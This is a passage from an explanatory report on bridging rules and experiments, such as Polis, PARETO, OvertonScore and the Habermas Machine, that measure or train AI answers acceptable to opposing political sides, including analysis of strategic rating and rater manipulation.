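Polis takes a different route. It first clusters participants by their votes on one another's comments, so that people who tend to agree end up in the same group, and then scores each comment by its support in every group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the nonprofit that maintains Polis, defines the score as a product:

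$$\text{consensus} = \prod_g \frac{\text{agrees in group } g + 1}{\text{votes in group } g + 2}$$

With the added 1 and 2, a group that hasn't voted gets an estimate of one half, and a few early votes can't produce an extreme estimate. In the carbon tax example, if an approval score of 0.90 means that 54 of side L's 60 raters agree, answer A scores (55/62) × (9/42) = 0.19 and answer C scores (37/62) × (25/42) = 0.36. Both scores are close to the plain products.

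A small group that unites against a comment can keep the comment's score low, however large the other groups are. If two groups agree unanimously with a comment and a third gives it 10% support, the score, which is the product of the groups' support, is about 0.10. A comment with 75% support in each of the three groups scores 0.42. The Computational Democracy Project presents this as protection against a tyranny of the majority.

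The score also depends on how many groups the clustering finds. For example, a fifth answer, E, leans slightly towards the tax and has approval scores of 0.70 on side L and 0.50 on side R. With two groups, C beats E by 0.36 to 0.35. If the clustering splits side L into two groups that feel the same way about both answers, the product counts side L's approval twice and E wins by 0.245 to 0.216, although no votes have changed. Maximin avoids this problem because a duplicate group can't change the lowest score, but it would still be sensitive to a split that isolated a few unusually discontented people.

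### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues define political neutrality using approval scores. Let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the two sides' approval of answer $y$ to question $x$. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal P(x)$, if no alternative raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. Maximum equal approval is the answer on that frontier with the smallest imbalance:

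$$\text{maximum equal approval} = \underset{y \in \mathcal P(x)}{\arg\min}\; f(s_1, s_2)$$

The function $f$ measures imbalance, for instance by the difference $|s_1 - s_2|$. The refusal D has equal approval of 0.40 on each side, but the restriction to the frontier excludes it because C is better for both sides. C is therefore the maximum equal approval. The outcome depends on which answers the developer tries. If the developer had never produced C, the frontier would consist of A, B and D, and the refusal would count as the neutral answer.

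In theory, the solution is unique if the frontier is continuous and includes answers that favour each side. Moving along the frontier in side L's favour raises $s_1$ and lowers $s_2$, so the gap $s_1 - s_2$ rises continuously from below zero to above zero and equals zero at exactly one point. Difference, ratio and maximin objectives all select this point, because the difference there is 0, the ratio is 1, and a step in either direction lowers one side's approval and therefore the minimum. The product can select a different point, because it can keep rising well past equality if each 0.02 gain in side L's approval lowers side R's by only 0.01.

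A developer can only test a finite number of answers, and none may land exactly on the line of equality. Suppose C is unavailable and the two most balanced answers on the frontier are these:

| Answer | Side L | Side R | Difference | Ratio | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| G | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 0.55 |

Difference and ratio choose F, while maximin chooses G. Moving from F to G lowers side R's approval by 0.05 and raises side L's by 0.30, and the lower of the two approval figures is higher under G than under F. Someone who cares about approval for its own sake will find it hard to justify F, though someone worried about the appearance of favouritism might choose it. Among answers on the same side of the line of equal approval, a more balanced one is better by all three measures, so only the most balanced answer on each side can be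 in contention. Stray and colleagues use the difference and found that other objectives gave similar results on their data. They add that a developer might prefer approval in proportion to each side's size, which would only need a different $f$.

### Choosing from a very large pool

A language model can write far more answers than anyone could rate, so a developer may want some assurance about the answers nobody tested. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, prove a result of this kind. They take a source of statements, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and measure the size of a set of statements by how often the source produces one of them. Any group of people can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough set of other statements. For a group that makes up a fraction $t$ of the population, the set must be larger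 than

$$1 - t + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. The statements that no group can block form the proportional veto core, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

Suppose the source produces each of the four carbon tax answers a quarter of the time, and set $\epsilon$ to zero. Side R is 40% of the raters, so it can block an answer if it prefers more than 60% of the pool to that answer. It blocks A because it prefers B, C and D, which make up 75% of the pool. Side L needs to prefer more than 40% of the pool, and it blocks both B and D. Nobody can block C. If side R shrank to 25 raters or fewer, it could no longer block A. Unlike maximin, which protects a side of any size, this rule protects a side in proportion to its numbers.

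Chooi and colleagues prove that the core makes up at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the pool, so it is never empty when $\epsilon$ is above zero. Suppose the $n$ voters take turns striking out the statements they like least, each removing a share $(1-\epsilon)/n$ of the pool, until a share $\epsilon$ remains. No group was entitled to block any of the remaining statements. If a group could block one, its members would together have struck out more than everything outside the set of statements they all prefer to it, so at least one member must have struck out a statement from inside that set. That member would have struck out the blocked statement first, so it could not have remained.

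To find such a statement, an algorithm must sample statements and question voters, and the required number of each grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$. Provably, no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ therefore requires about four times as many samples and questions, but neither number grows with the number of possible statements, even if there are billions.

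However, the guarantee depends on the source of the answers. If the model argued for the tax (A) in 70% of its answers and gave each of the others 10% of the time, side R would prefer only 30% of the pool to A and couldn't block it. Side L could block C because it would prefer 70% of the pool to C. The core would contain only A. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. In their simulations with AI-written statements and invented voters, a language model that wrote its own compromise usually did well by this measure, but did much worse when it wasn't properly tuned to the population.

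### Disapproval as a tactic

A rule that gives each side a veto may tempt a side to use it. Disapproving of everything is the obvious tactic, and it usually backfires. If side R reports 0.10 for all four answers, the lower of the two sides' scores is 0.10 for every answer, so all four tie under maximin. Under the product rule, A wins because only side L's scores affect the ranking. Maximum equal approval also selects A, because side R has reported no preference and A is best for side L.

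Selective disapproval works much better. Suppose side R reports 0.90 for B, its favourite, and 0.10 for the rest, while side L answers honestly. B now wins under both rules, because the lower of its two scores (0.20) and the product of the two (0.18) are each the highest of any answer. B also becomes the maximum equal approval answer, since only A and B remain on the frontier and B has the smaller gap between the two sides' scores. Side R gets an answer it rates 0.90 instead of one it honestly rated 0.60.

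If side L does the same in favour of A, the product rule produces a tie between A and B, with C far behind. A coin toss between A and B gives each side an expected approval of 0.55, slightly less than the 0.60 each would have had from C. Each side does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but when both exaggerate, both do worse than if neither had. In a side of 40, one rater can move the average by at most 0.025, so the tactic requires coordination or a widespread habit of marking down compromises.

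The proportional veto core is somewhat resistant to dishonest rankings, at least in the four-answer example with equal shares. With 40% of the raters, side R can block an answer only by placing it last. If it dishonestly places C last, it can no longer block A, the answer it likes least, and A becomes the only answer in the core.

Community Notes handles blanket disapproval well by giving a low leniency term to anyone who rates everything unhelpful. Selective disapproval is harder to detect. Truong and colleagues simulated it by running the published program on 20,000 artificial notes and 10,750 artificial raters, some of whom maliciously marked down helpful notes that had a particular slant. Once these malicious raters made up about 20% of the total, the program published none of the helpful notes they targeted but continued to publish the rest. When honest raters were also polarised or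 chose which notes to rate according to slant, as few as 5% malicious raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. The program failed to screen them out because there were enough of them to shift the consensus it used to judge raters.

These simulated saboteurs knew each note's true helpfulness, which no real rater does, so the percentages probably overstate the danger from the same number of real people. But the simulation spread them at random across the notes, while a real campaign can send everyone to a single note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate a note on one of his posts as unhelpful. The note had reached helpful status in about three hours and lost it after about a day. The timing suggests that the appeal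 may have caused the loss, though notes also lose that status without a campaign. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and a second one.

Goyal and colleagues propose a repair that multiplies the note's intercept by a number $\rho_u$ for each rater. This number measures how closely his past ratings followed the estimated quality of notes, after the model has removed the effects of his leniency and viewpoint. Raters with a low $\rho_u$ have less influence. It would be simpler to give more weight to raters whose behaviour the model predicts well, but they found that this favours extreme partisans, who are very predictable. In their tests on 45 million real ratings, the repair matched the standard model's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings and reduced the damage from simulated attacks. They don't claim that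 it makes manipulation pointless. Someone who rates honestly for months and lies only about the notes that matter to him would keep most of his influence.

A developer who recruits raters and assigns answers to them at random can prevent a large group from all choosing to rate the same answer, but random assignment doesn't stop raters on one side from marking down every balanced answer they see.

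### Where the sides come from

To use any rule that compares sides, one must specify the sides or infer them. Stray and colleagues ask raters one "canonical question" for each issue, a common survey question that captures the main disagreement, such as whether abortion should be legal. The sides then match the dispute at hand, but someone has to choose the question, and people could lie about their position. Lying to join the other side is a weak tactic. In the carbon tax example, 54 of side L's 60 raters would have to pose as members of side R and keep praising A for A to beat C under maximin.

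Community Notes infers viewpoints along a single dimension, and Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second only reduced the error on unseen ratings from 0.076 to 0.073. However, their data had a median of four ratings per note, so they had little chance of detecting a finer structure. Goyal and colleagues defend using a single dimension by noting that one explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. Members of Congress vote under party discipline, so that figure probably overstates how well one dimension describes the public.

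Placing raters on a single line fails when a dispute divides both camps in the same way. Suppose the line separates liberals from conservatives, and four of five raters in each camp find a note helpful. The hand calculation gives an intercept of 0.62 and a viewpoint of zero, so the program publishes the note as one that bridges the two camps. The two dissenters may represent a real side that objects to every note of this kind, but the model has no term for what they have in common, so on such an issue the rule amounts to pooling all the ratings.

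The program also infers a rater's viewpoint poorly when it has few of his ratings. The penalties pull his viewpoint towards zero, so the model treats him as neutral, and Goyal and colleagues point out that neutral raters can have the most influence on a note's score. In the hand calculation, the note that ten people on side L had rated helpful got an intercept of 0.14, and two more helpful ratings from people at viewpoint zero raise it to 0.77. If those two are actually side L supporters with short histories, the program has counted partisan support as broad support. The requirement of ten earlier ratings reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

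Polis also infers groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no single right way to detect the groups in a conversation, and mentions that they could instead be defined by people's answers to a few hand-picked comments. Chooi and colleagues avoid choosing groups by giving every possible group a veto, but their result then depends on the mix of statements the source produces. Choosing that mix takes as much judgment as choosing the sides, and the people affected may find that choice harder to inspect.

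## Experiments in which opposing sides rate the same answers

The approval scores in the carbon tax example are invented, and a bridging rule's usefulness depends on the real ones. If an answer could please one side only by annoying the other, a balanced answer would please neither. Stray and colleagues tested this by asking thousands of Americans on opposing sides to judge the same answers. They released the data in May 2026 under the name PARETO.

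### How the PARETO study worked

The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans are divided, including abortion, gun control, deportation and a carbon tax. For each issue, they took ten questions from posts on the discussion site Reddit and edited them lightly. Two of the ten were neutral in tone, four were charged in favour of the policy and four against it. One neutral question was whether abortion should be legal, and one charged question was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

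Each of the 200 questions got eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five were default answers, written without any instruction about political stance, one each from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Llama Maverick, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one. For the balanced answer, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 its two one-sided answers and told it to write a brief opening, shorten the two answers to paragraphs of equal length, and close with a sentence or two on the trade-offs. The paragraph supporting the policy came first for half of the questions. All answers were meant to be about 150 words long.

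The 7,434 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Each participant got four issues at random. For each issue, they stated their own position, which determined their side, and then read one answer without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". This produced 208,152 ratings.

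The approval score counts strong disagreement as 0, disagreement as 0.25, a neutral reply as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average reply fell a little short of "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

To average across issues, Stray and colleagues labelled one side of each issue more liberal and the other more conservative. A self-described conservative who opposes the death penalty is counted on the liberal side of that issue.

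### What the two sides approved of

The table gives the averages over all 20 issues. The last two columns show how often each type of answer was on the Pareto frontier and how often it was the maximum equal approval answer.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
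| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

Opponents on an issue often approved of the same answer. Every issue had at least one type of answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 with both. Approval from both sides was harder to get on abortion and healthcare.

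The cleanest comparison is between GPT's default and balanced answers, because the same model wrote both. Switching to the balanced answer raised approval on the conservative side by 0.08 and lowered it on the liberal side by 0.03. That is a good tradeoff for anyone who cares about the less satisfied side, though liberals would have reason to notice the drop.

Grok's default answer had the same average gap between the sides as the balanced answer, 0.01, but both sides liked it less. It was on the frontier for only one issue in 20, so an even score alone is weak evidence of quality. Grok's average gap was small because larger gaps on individual issues cancelled out. Its answers did better with the liberal side on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and better with the conservative side on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. The other four defaults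 did better with liberals on average, though most defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and hate speech.

Maximin, a bridging rule, selects the balanced answer from these averages. A pooled mean of the same scores also selects it if liberals make up about 23% to 72% of the raters. GPT's default answer wins between about 72% and 81%, and its liberal answer wins above that. So on a typical issue, a developer who pooled approval ratings from a moderately lopsided group would pick the same type of answer as one who used a bridging rule. This is reassuring about pooled ratings, but less so about ordinary preference training, which uses choices between answers. Each side gave its highest average score to the answer that argued its own case. If people also chose that way in direct comparisons, the larger side would outvote the smaller one.

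### What balance costs

The one-sided answers show roughly how much approval a model loses by not simply agreeing with the user. On average, conservative approval fell from 0.74 for an agreeing answer to 0.68 for a balanced one, and liberal approval fell from 0.75 to 0.69, a drop of about 8% for each side. The drop was much larger on some issues. Conservative approval fell 26% on abortion, and liberal approval fell 14% on moving police funding to social services.

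Stray and colleagues attribute the largest losses to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all, since the balanced answers gave each side a paragraph. This is plausible, and one participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". But paragraphs of equal length may contain arguments of unequal strength, and GPT-5.4 decided what to cut from each. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

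The average loss may also be higher than 8% for real users. No participant saw two answers on the same issue, so nobody had to choose between a balanced answer and a flattering one. The agreeing answers all came from one model, which was told to state its side's arguments as plain facts. A more tactful agreeing answer might have scored higher than 0.75.

People rated a one-sided case for their own position about as fair as an answer that gave both positions. Average agreement that an answer was fair fell by 2% or less when they saw the balanced answer instead. The ratings for approval, fairness, bias, inclusion and quality of summary all moved together, and Stray and colleagues interpret them as measures of a single underlying attitude. This makes "approval" a robust measure of that attitude, but the fairness ratings can't serve as an independent check on it.

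Participants also had to explain what they liked or disliked, and the researchers used a language model to sort these comments. Participants gave balanced answers strongly negative ratings in 4% of readings, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided answers. Among those who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45% complained that it was one-sided or unbalanced, 20% that it was unclear or incoherent, and 10% that it presented a false balance. These percentages are rough because there were only about 150 such readings. The complaint that balanced answers were one-sided fits the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

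Charged questions lowered approval compared with neutral ones, especially for default answers. Participants may have marked answers down because they disliked the questions, or the models may have answered worse. Some evidence suggests that models answer differently when a question reveals what the user thinks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with views people expressed in real discussions, and reports that models cover fewer of those views once they know the user's belief. A balanced answer on the carbon tax may therefore be harder to get from a model when the user has made his opinion plain than when he asks a neutral question.

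### Sides that don't match parties

The study determined each participant's side separately for each issue, which mattered because most participants took the conservative side on some of their four issues and the liberal side on others. Stray and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's positions vary most. The first direction separated liberals from conservatives, but the second accounted for almost as much of the variation, and some issues aligned more closely with the second.

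The sparse data probably exaggerate this result. Each participant gave a position on only four of the 20 issues, which leaves 80% of the table empty and makes any common pattern harder to find. The researchers also found that liberal positions on different issues all correlated positively with one another. So party is a decent rough guide to someone's side, but a test that sorted people by party would put many of them on the wrong side of a particular issue.

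### How far the PARETO results reach

The 208,152 ratings provide less evidence about each answer than the total suggests, because each reading produced seven ratings. There were 29,736 readings of 1,600 answers, or about 19 per answer, with nine or ten from each side. Stray and colleagues therefore averaged the ten answers of each type on an issue. When they report an "answer" with a score above 0.60 on both sides, they mean a type of answer, such as Claude's ten default answers on gun control. Some of those ten may have scored much lower than the average. Their definition of maximum equal approval, however, applies to one question at a time.

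The averages for each issue come from only about 93 people per side. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a guess, the gap between the sides on one issue has a standard error of about 0.04. Many of the gaps are no bigger than that, so chance probably decided whether the balanced answer won or lost on some issues. The averages over all 20 issues are much more reliable.

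Several features of the design limit what the results say about ordinary use.

- People judged answers to strangers' questions. The survey asked them to imagine that an AI had given the answer, whereas someone who writes a hostile question himself may have less patience with a balanced reply.
- The researchers capped the length, removed the formatting and switched off the models' extended reasoning. This makes the answers easier to compare but less like what users of these products see.
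- Only GPT-5.4 wrote balanced answers, to one template. Another model might do better or worse, and the study can't separate the effect of the model from that of the format.
- All participants were Americans who take surveys for pay. The researchers aimed for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals, and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. Averaging each side separately removes the effect of unequal numbers. It can't make the conservatives on Prolific typical of conservatives elsewhere.

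The largest gap is that nobody trained a model on the ratings. In *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) planned to adjust a model towards the answer of maximum equal approval and test it on questions outside its training data. He also planned to include factual questions and to measure people's opinions before and after they read an answer, to test whether it persuaded them. The published study covers only issues that depend on values and reports no measure of persuasion. Its results support using approval from both sides to evaluate models, but they are much weaker evidence about using it to train them, because GPT-5.4 wrote its balanced answers by following instructions and had no chance to learn what raters reward.

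### Asking which party an answer favours

The political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had earlier asked Americans the simpler question of which party an answer favoured. They collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and showed them to people in pairs without naming the models. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) reproduces their abstract, which reports 180,126 assessments by 10,007 people. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. Stanford's business school reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the questions.

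*Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) lists Google's models as the least slanted and OpenAI's as the most. The PARETO results, from a year later and with newer models, partly match this ranking. GPT's default answers had the largest gap between the sides, but Gemini's gap was slightly larger than Claude's and much larger than Grok's. The two studies used different questions, models and measures, so some disagreement is unsurprising.

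Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also gave the models a short instruction to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, people saw less slant in them, and Republicans reported modestly more interest in using the models. Conservative approval also rose when GPT-5.4 gave a balanced answer instead of its default one. But an ambivalent answer isn't necessarily balanced. A model can look less slanted by explaining both parties' positions or neither, and we can't tell which it did by asking people which party an answer favours.

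Perceived slant has other limits as a measure. It refers to two parties, so it can miss an answer that favours one side of a dispute within both parties. People may also see slant in an accurate answer because the facts suit one party. But the question is easy to understand and requires no list of issue positions, and because Republicans and Democrats nearly agreed, the result is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint.

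### Counting the viewpoints in an answer

Experiments that measure approval or slant divide people into two camps. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead tried to find all the viewpoints on a question and count how many an answer represents. The idea comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which describes a model as "Overton-pluralistic" if it gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.

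They recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions. Fifteen came from the slant study and the rest concerned personal values, such as religion and family. Each participant took three questions. For each one, he wrote down his own view, rated how well the answers of eight models represented it on a scale from 1 to 5, and voted on at least ten views that others had written. The researchers then grouped people with a version of the Polis clustering method and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer represents a viewpoint if its group gives an average rating of at least 4, which stands for "mostly represented". The score for one question is

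$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of viewpoints the answer represents}}{\text{number of viewpoints found}}$$

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

On gun control, for example, the clustering found six viewpoints. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of them, so its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33. Those two groups contained about 66% of the participants, so its score was 0.66 when viewpoints were weighted by size. The other seven models scored zero on both versions. PARETO used the same gun control question with two sides. If the four further groups are real, they show how much a two-sided test may leave out.

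Adjusted for question difficulty, scores ranged from 0.350 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3, out of a possible 1. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models represented it, the total is still only 0.69. The weighted scores averaged 0.48, less than the 0.52 a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question. Only DeepSeek V3 beat 0.52.

These scores look poor next to the PARETO results, partly because of the cut-off at 4. A PARETO approval score of 0.68 equals 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 5. If people rated representation the way they rated approval, an answer with that score on both sides would count as representing nobody. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried cut-offs between 3.6 and 4 and describe the ranking of the models as stable. The top three models stayed the same, but the typical rank correlation with the original order was 0.64, which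 means that about five of the 28 pairs of models changed places.

The viewpoint groups are less reliable. Each question had about 60 participants, and the political questions produced 9.6 groups on average, so many groups were tiny. On universal basic income, three models got a sixth of the available score for representing a group of one person, 1.7% of the participants. The researchers defend the groups because people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But the method used those votes to form the groups, which partly explains the difference. The weighted score is probably the better of the two, because it avoids giving one person as much influence as a majority.

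A count of viewpoints can also reward an answer for listing as many positions as possible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends pairing coverage with validity, the share of an answer's perspectives that people hold or find defensible. Stray and colleagues object that adding perspectives always improves the OvertonScore, even though it makes answers longer and can reduce another group's approval. Their objection holds for the score's definition, but it is less clear that measured scores always rise, because people may feel poorly represented when their view gets one line out of twenty.

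Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them from a participant's written view and ratings of other answers. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each ranking remained largely human. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking on the same questions. Most of the discrepancy comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked second to last and the predictor ranked first. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The predicted scores for newer models, including 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro, are therefore tentative, and using the predictor to supply rewards for training would be risky.

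### The same refusal under three measures

The three measures can give different results for the same answer, as the carbon tax example shows. The table shows each measure for the four answers, assuming two equally common viewpoints and the approval scores used earlier.

| Answer | Perceived slant | Coverage | Approval, side L and side R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, for the tax | Towards Democrats | 1/2 | 0.90 and 0.20 |
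| B, against the tax | Towards Republicans | 1/2 | 0.20 and 0.90 |
| C, balanced | None | 2/2 if both groups rate it at least 4, otherwise less | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| D, refusal | None | 0 | 0.40 and 0.40 |

A refusal favours neither party, so a slant test ranks it level with the balanced answer. Its coverage is zero because it represents nobody's view, and both sides approve of it less than the balanced answer. The one-sided answers count as representing somebody, and ranking by coverage would put them above a balanced answer that both groups rated 3.9. Ranking by maximin would still put that balanced answer first.

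Stray and colleagues give refusal as an example of an answer that has no slant but doesn't maximise approval. However, they didn't measure how people rate refusals, and the 0.40 in the table is an assumption. Some people may prefer a model that stays out of politics, and if enough people on both sides do, a refusal could score well.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared slant with coverage for seven models, using the 15 questions that appear in both studies. Models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions, but the slant study ranked it as the second most slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between neutrality and representation. With only seven models, a correlation needs to be about 0.75 in size to be unlikely to arise by chance,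 so this result is at most weak evidence of a trade-off.

In the PARETO data, people who felt that an answer included their view also tended to approve of it and to see less bias against them. This is consistent with the negative correlation between models. A person who agrees with an answer tends to rate everything about it highly, whereas a comparison between models tests whether the model that includes the most people's views also seems the fairest. Testing this would require a study in which people on every side rate the same refusals, vague answers and balanced answers on all three measures.

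## Experiments that train models on the preferences of divided groups

GPT-5.4 wrote PARETO's balanced answers by following a template, so people's ratings of the answers had no influence on how it wrote them. Four years earlier, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, had trained a model to write consensus statements for small groups of people who disagreed about British politics. They trained it on the group members' ratings of its statements.

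### A statement for five people

To build a large set of questions that people disagree about, the researchers first wrote 152, such as "Should we cut the subsidy to the BBC?", and had a language model produce thousands more in the same style. After removing duplicates and questions likely to attract extremist views, they had 2,922. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK through a crowdsourcing site and sorted them into 746 small groups. The procedure for each question had five steps.

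1. Each member wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion.
2. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model read one member's opinion and one candidate, and predicted how strongly that member would agree. It repeated this for every member and every candidate.
4. A social welfare function, which is a formula that turns individual scores into a score for the group, combined the predictions. The candidate with the highest score went to the group.
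5. The members rated the statement for agreement and for quality on seven-point scales.

This reward model takes a person's opinion as part of its input, so it can score a statement separately for each person, whereas an ordinary reward model gives one score for everybody. It can therefore predict that a statement will please four people and annoy the fifth.

To improve the candidate statements, the researchers trained Chinchilla to imitate statements that people had rated as well written. They ignored whether people agreed with those statements, so that the model would keep proposing a variety of positions. They trained the reward model on 10,434 pairs of statements that the same person had rated more than one point apart. They then used it to choose among 16 candidates, but not to train Chinchilla. This left little risk of Chinchilla exploiting the reward model's mistakes, a risk that grows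 when a model trains against a reward for thousands of rounds.

### Which rule combines the scores

The social welfare functions all belong to one family. If $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$ and there are $n$ people, the group's score is

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the formula penalises inequality. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the ordinary mean, which amounts to pooling. The result approaches the $n$th root of the product of the scores as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and the lowest score, which is maximin, as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

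In the carbon tax example, 60 raters give answer A a score of 0.90 and 40 give it 0.20. Its group score is 0.62 at $\alpha = 0$ and 0.49 at $\alpha = 1$, and it approaches 0.20 as $\alpha$ increases further. Everyone gives the balanced answer, C, a score of 0.60, so its group score is 0.60 at every $\alpha$. C overtakes A once $\alpha$ passes about 0.17, so even a small penalty for inequality changes which answer scores highest.

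The choice of rule made no reliable difference with real groups. Bakker and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the mean, the product and maximin each selected statements. No rule's statements scored highest on the measure that rule was meant to maximize. The only statistically significant difference was the opposite of what was intended, as statements selected by the mean had a higher minimum rating than those selected by maximin, the rule meant to maximize that rating.

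Bakker and colleagues think this null result arose partly because selecting by the mean already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters. Two other reasons are plausible. All 16 candidates came from one model reading the same opinions, so a group may never have faced a choice as stark as the one between A and C. Maximin also depends on the single lowest prediction, so one wrong prediction can decide the outcome, whereas errors partly cancel in a mean. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the rule doesn't matter in general.

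### What the groups thought of the statements

In more than 70% of comparisons, the trained model's statements beat those of a Chinchilla model given only a prompt, without this training. The advantage held on topics the researchers had excluded from training.

On about half of the questions, members of a group took different positions beforehand. On 41% of these, everybody in the group at least mildly agreed with at least one of the trained model's statements. The figure was 34% for the untrained model and 32% for the trained model without the selection step. Training and selection helped, but most of the unanimity did not require learning from ratings.

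The model's best statement also beat the best opinion written by another group member 65% of the time. This is a weak comparison, because people wrote their opinions to express their own views, not to persuade anyone.

Some of the statements took a side. In one group of four, three members opposed a ban on smoking in the home and one supported it. The model's statement proposed banning smoking in public places but not in the home. The three opponents agreed with the statement, and the supporter somewhat disagreed. The statement gave the majority's position with a concession rather than a balanced answer. Another statement, on subsidies for house prices, reproduced most of one participant's paragraph, including his worry about "a handout to the idle". A model trained to write consensus statements might therefore give quite different answers from one trained to be balanced.

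To check that the model was using people's opinions, Bakker and colleagues based some statements on only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling the members. Members whose opinions were left out rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale than those whose opinions were included (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but both rated the statements' quality similarly. So part of the model's success came from using the members' opinions, and not only from writing agreeable prose. A chatbot's default answer can't benefit in the same way, because it goes to millions of people whose opinions the model hasn't been given.

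Bakker and colleagues also warned that people may have used "quality" as a stand-in for agreement, and that confident or authoritative writers could gain more influence over the result. Their participants may have been more alike than the British public, which would have made agreement easier to find.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) extended the method and tested it on 5,734 people. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

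The new system let people criticise a draft. Each member of a group of about five spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. The machine produced several statements, and the members ranked them and criticised the winner in writing. The machine then wrote revised statements using the opinions, the criticisms and the first winner. The members ranked these too, then chose between the original winner and the revised one. A round took about 15 minutes, and the members never spoke to one another.

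Tessler and colleagues also replaced the social welfare function with a simulated election. The reward model predicted how each member would rank 16 candidates, and the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting, picked the winner. This method prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, but it always elects a candidate that beats every other one head-to-head, if there is one. It would therefore choose A, the case for the tax, from the four carbon tax answers if the group had three members on side L and two on side R. The machine selects a common-ground statement only if the language model generates one and a majority prefers it to a partisan statement.

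Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases, depending on the cohort. To test whether this was simply because they had put more work into it, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms, then showed them some statements that used the criticisms and others that ignored them. The groups ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after an adjustment for length. Outside judges found them clearer and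 more informative, but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's advantage was modest, and because the mediators were trained amateurs, it is little evidence of how the machine would compare with professionals.

### Less divided groups

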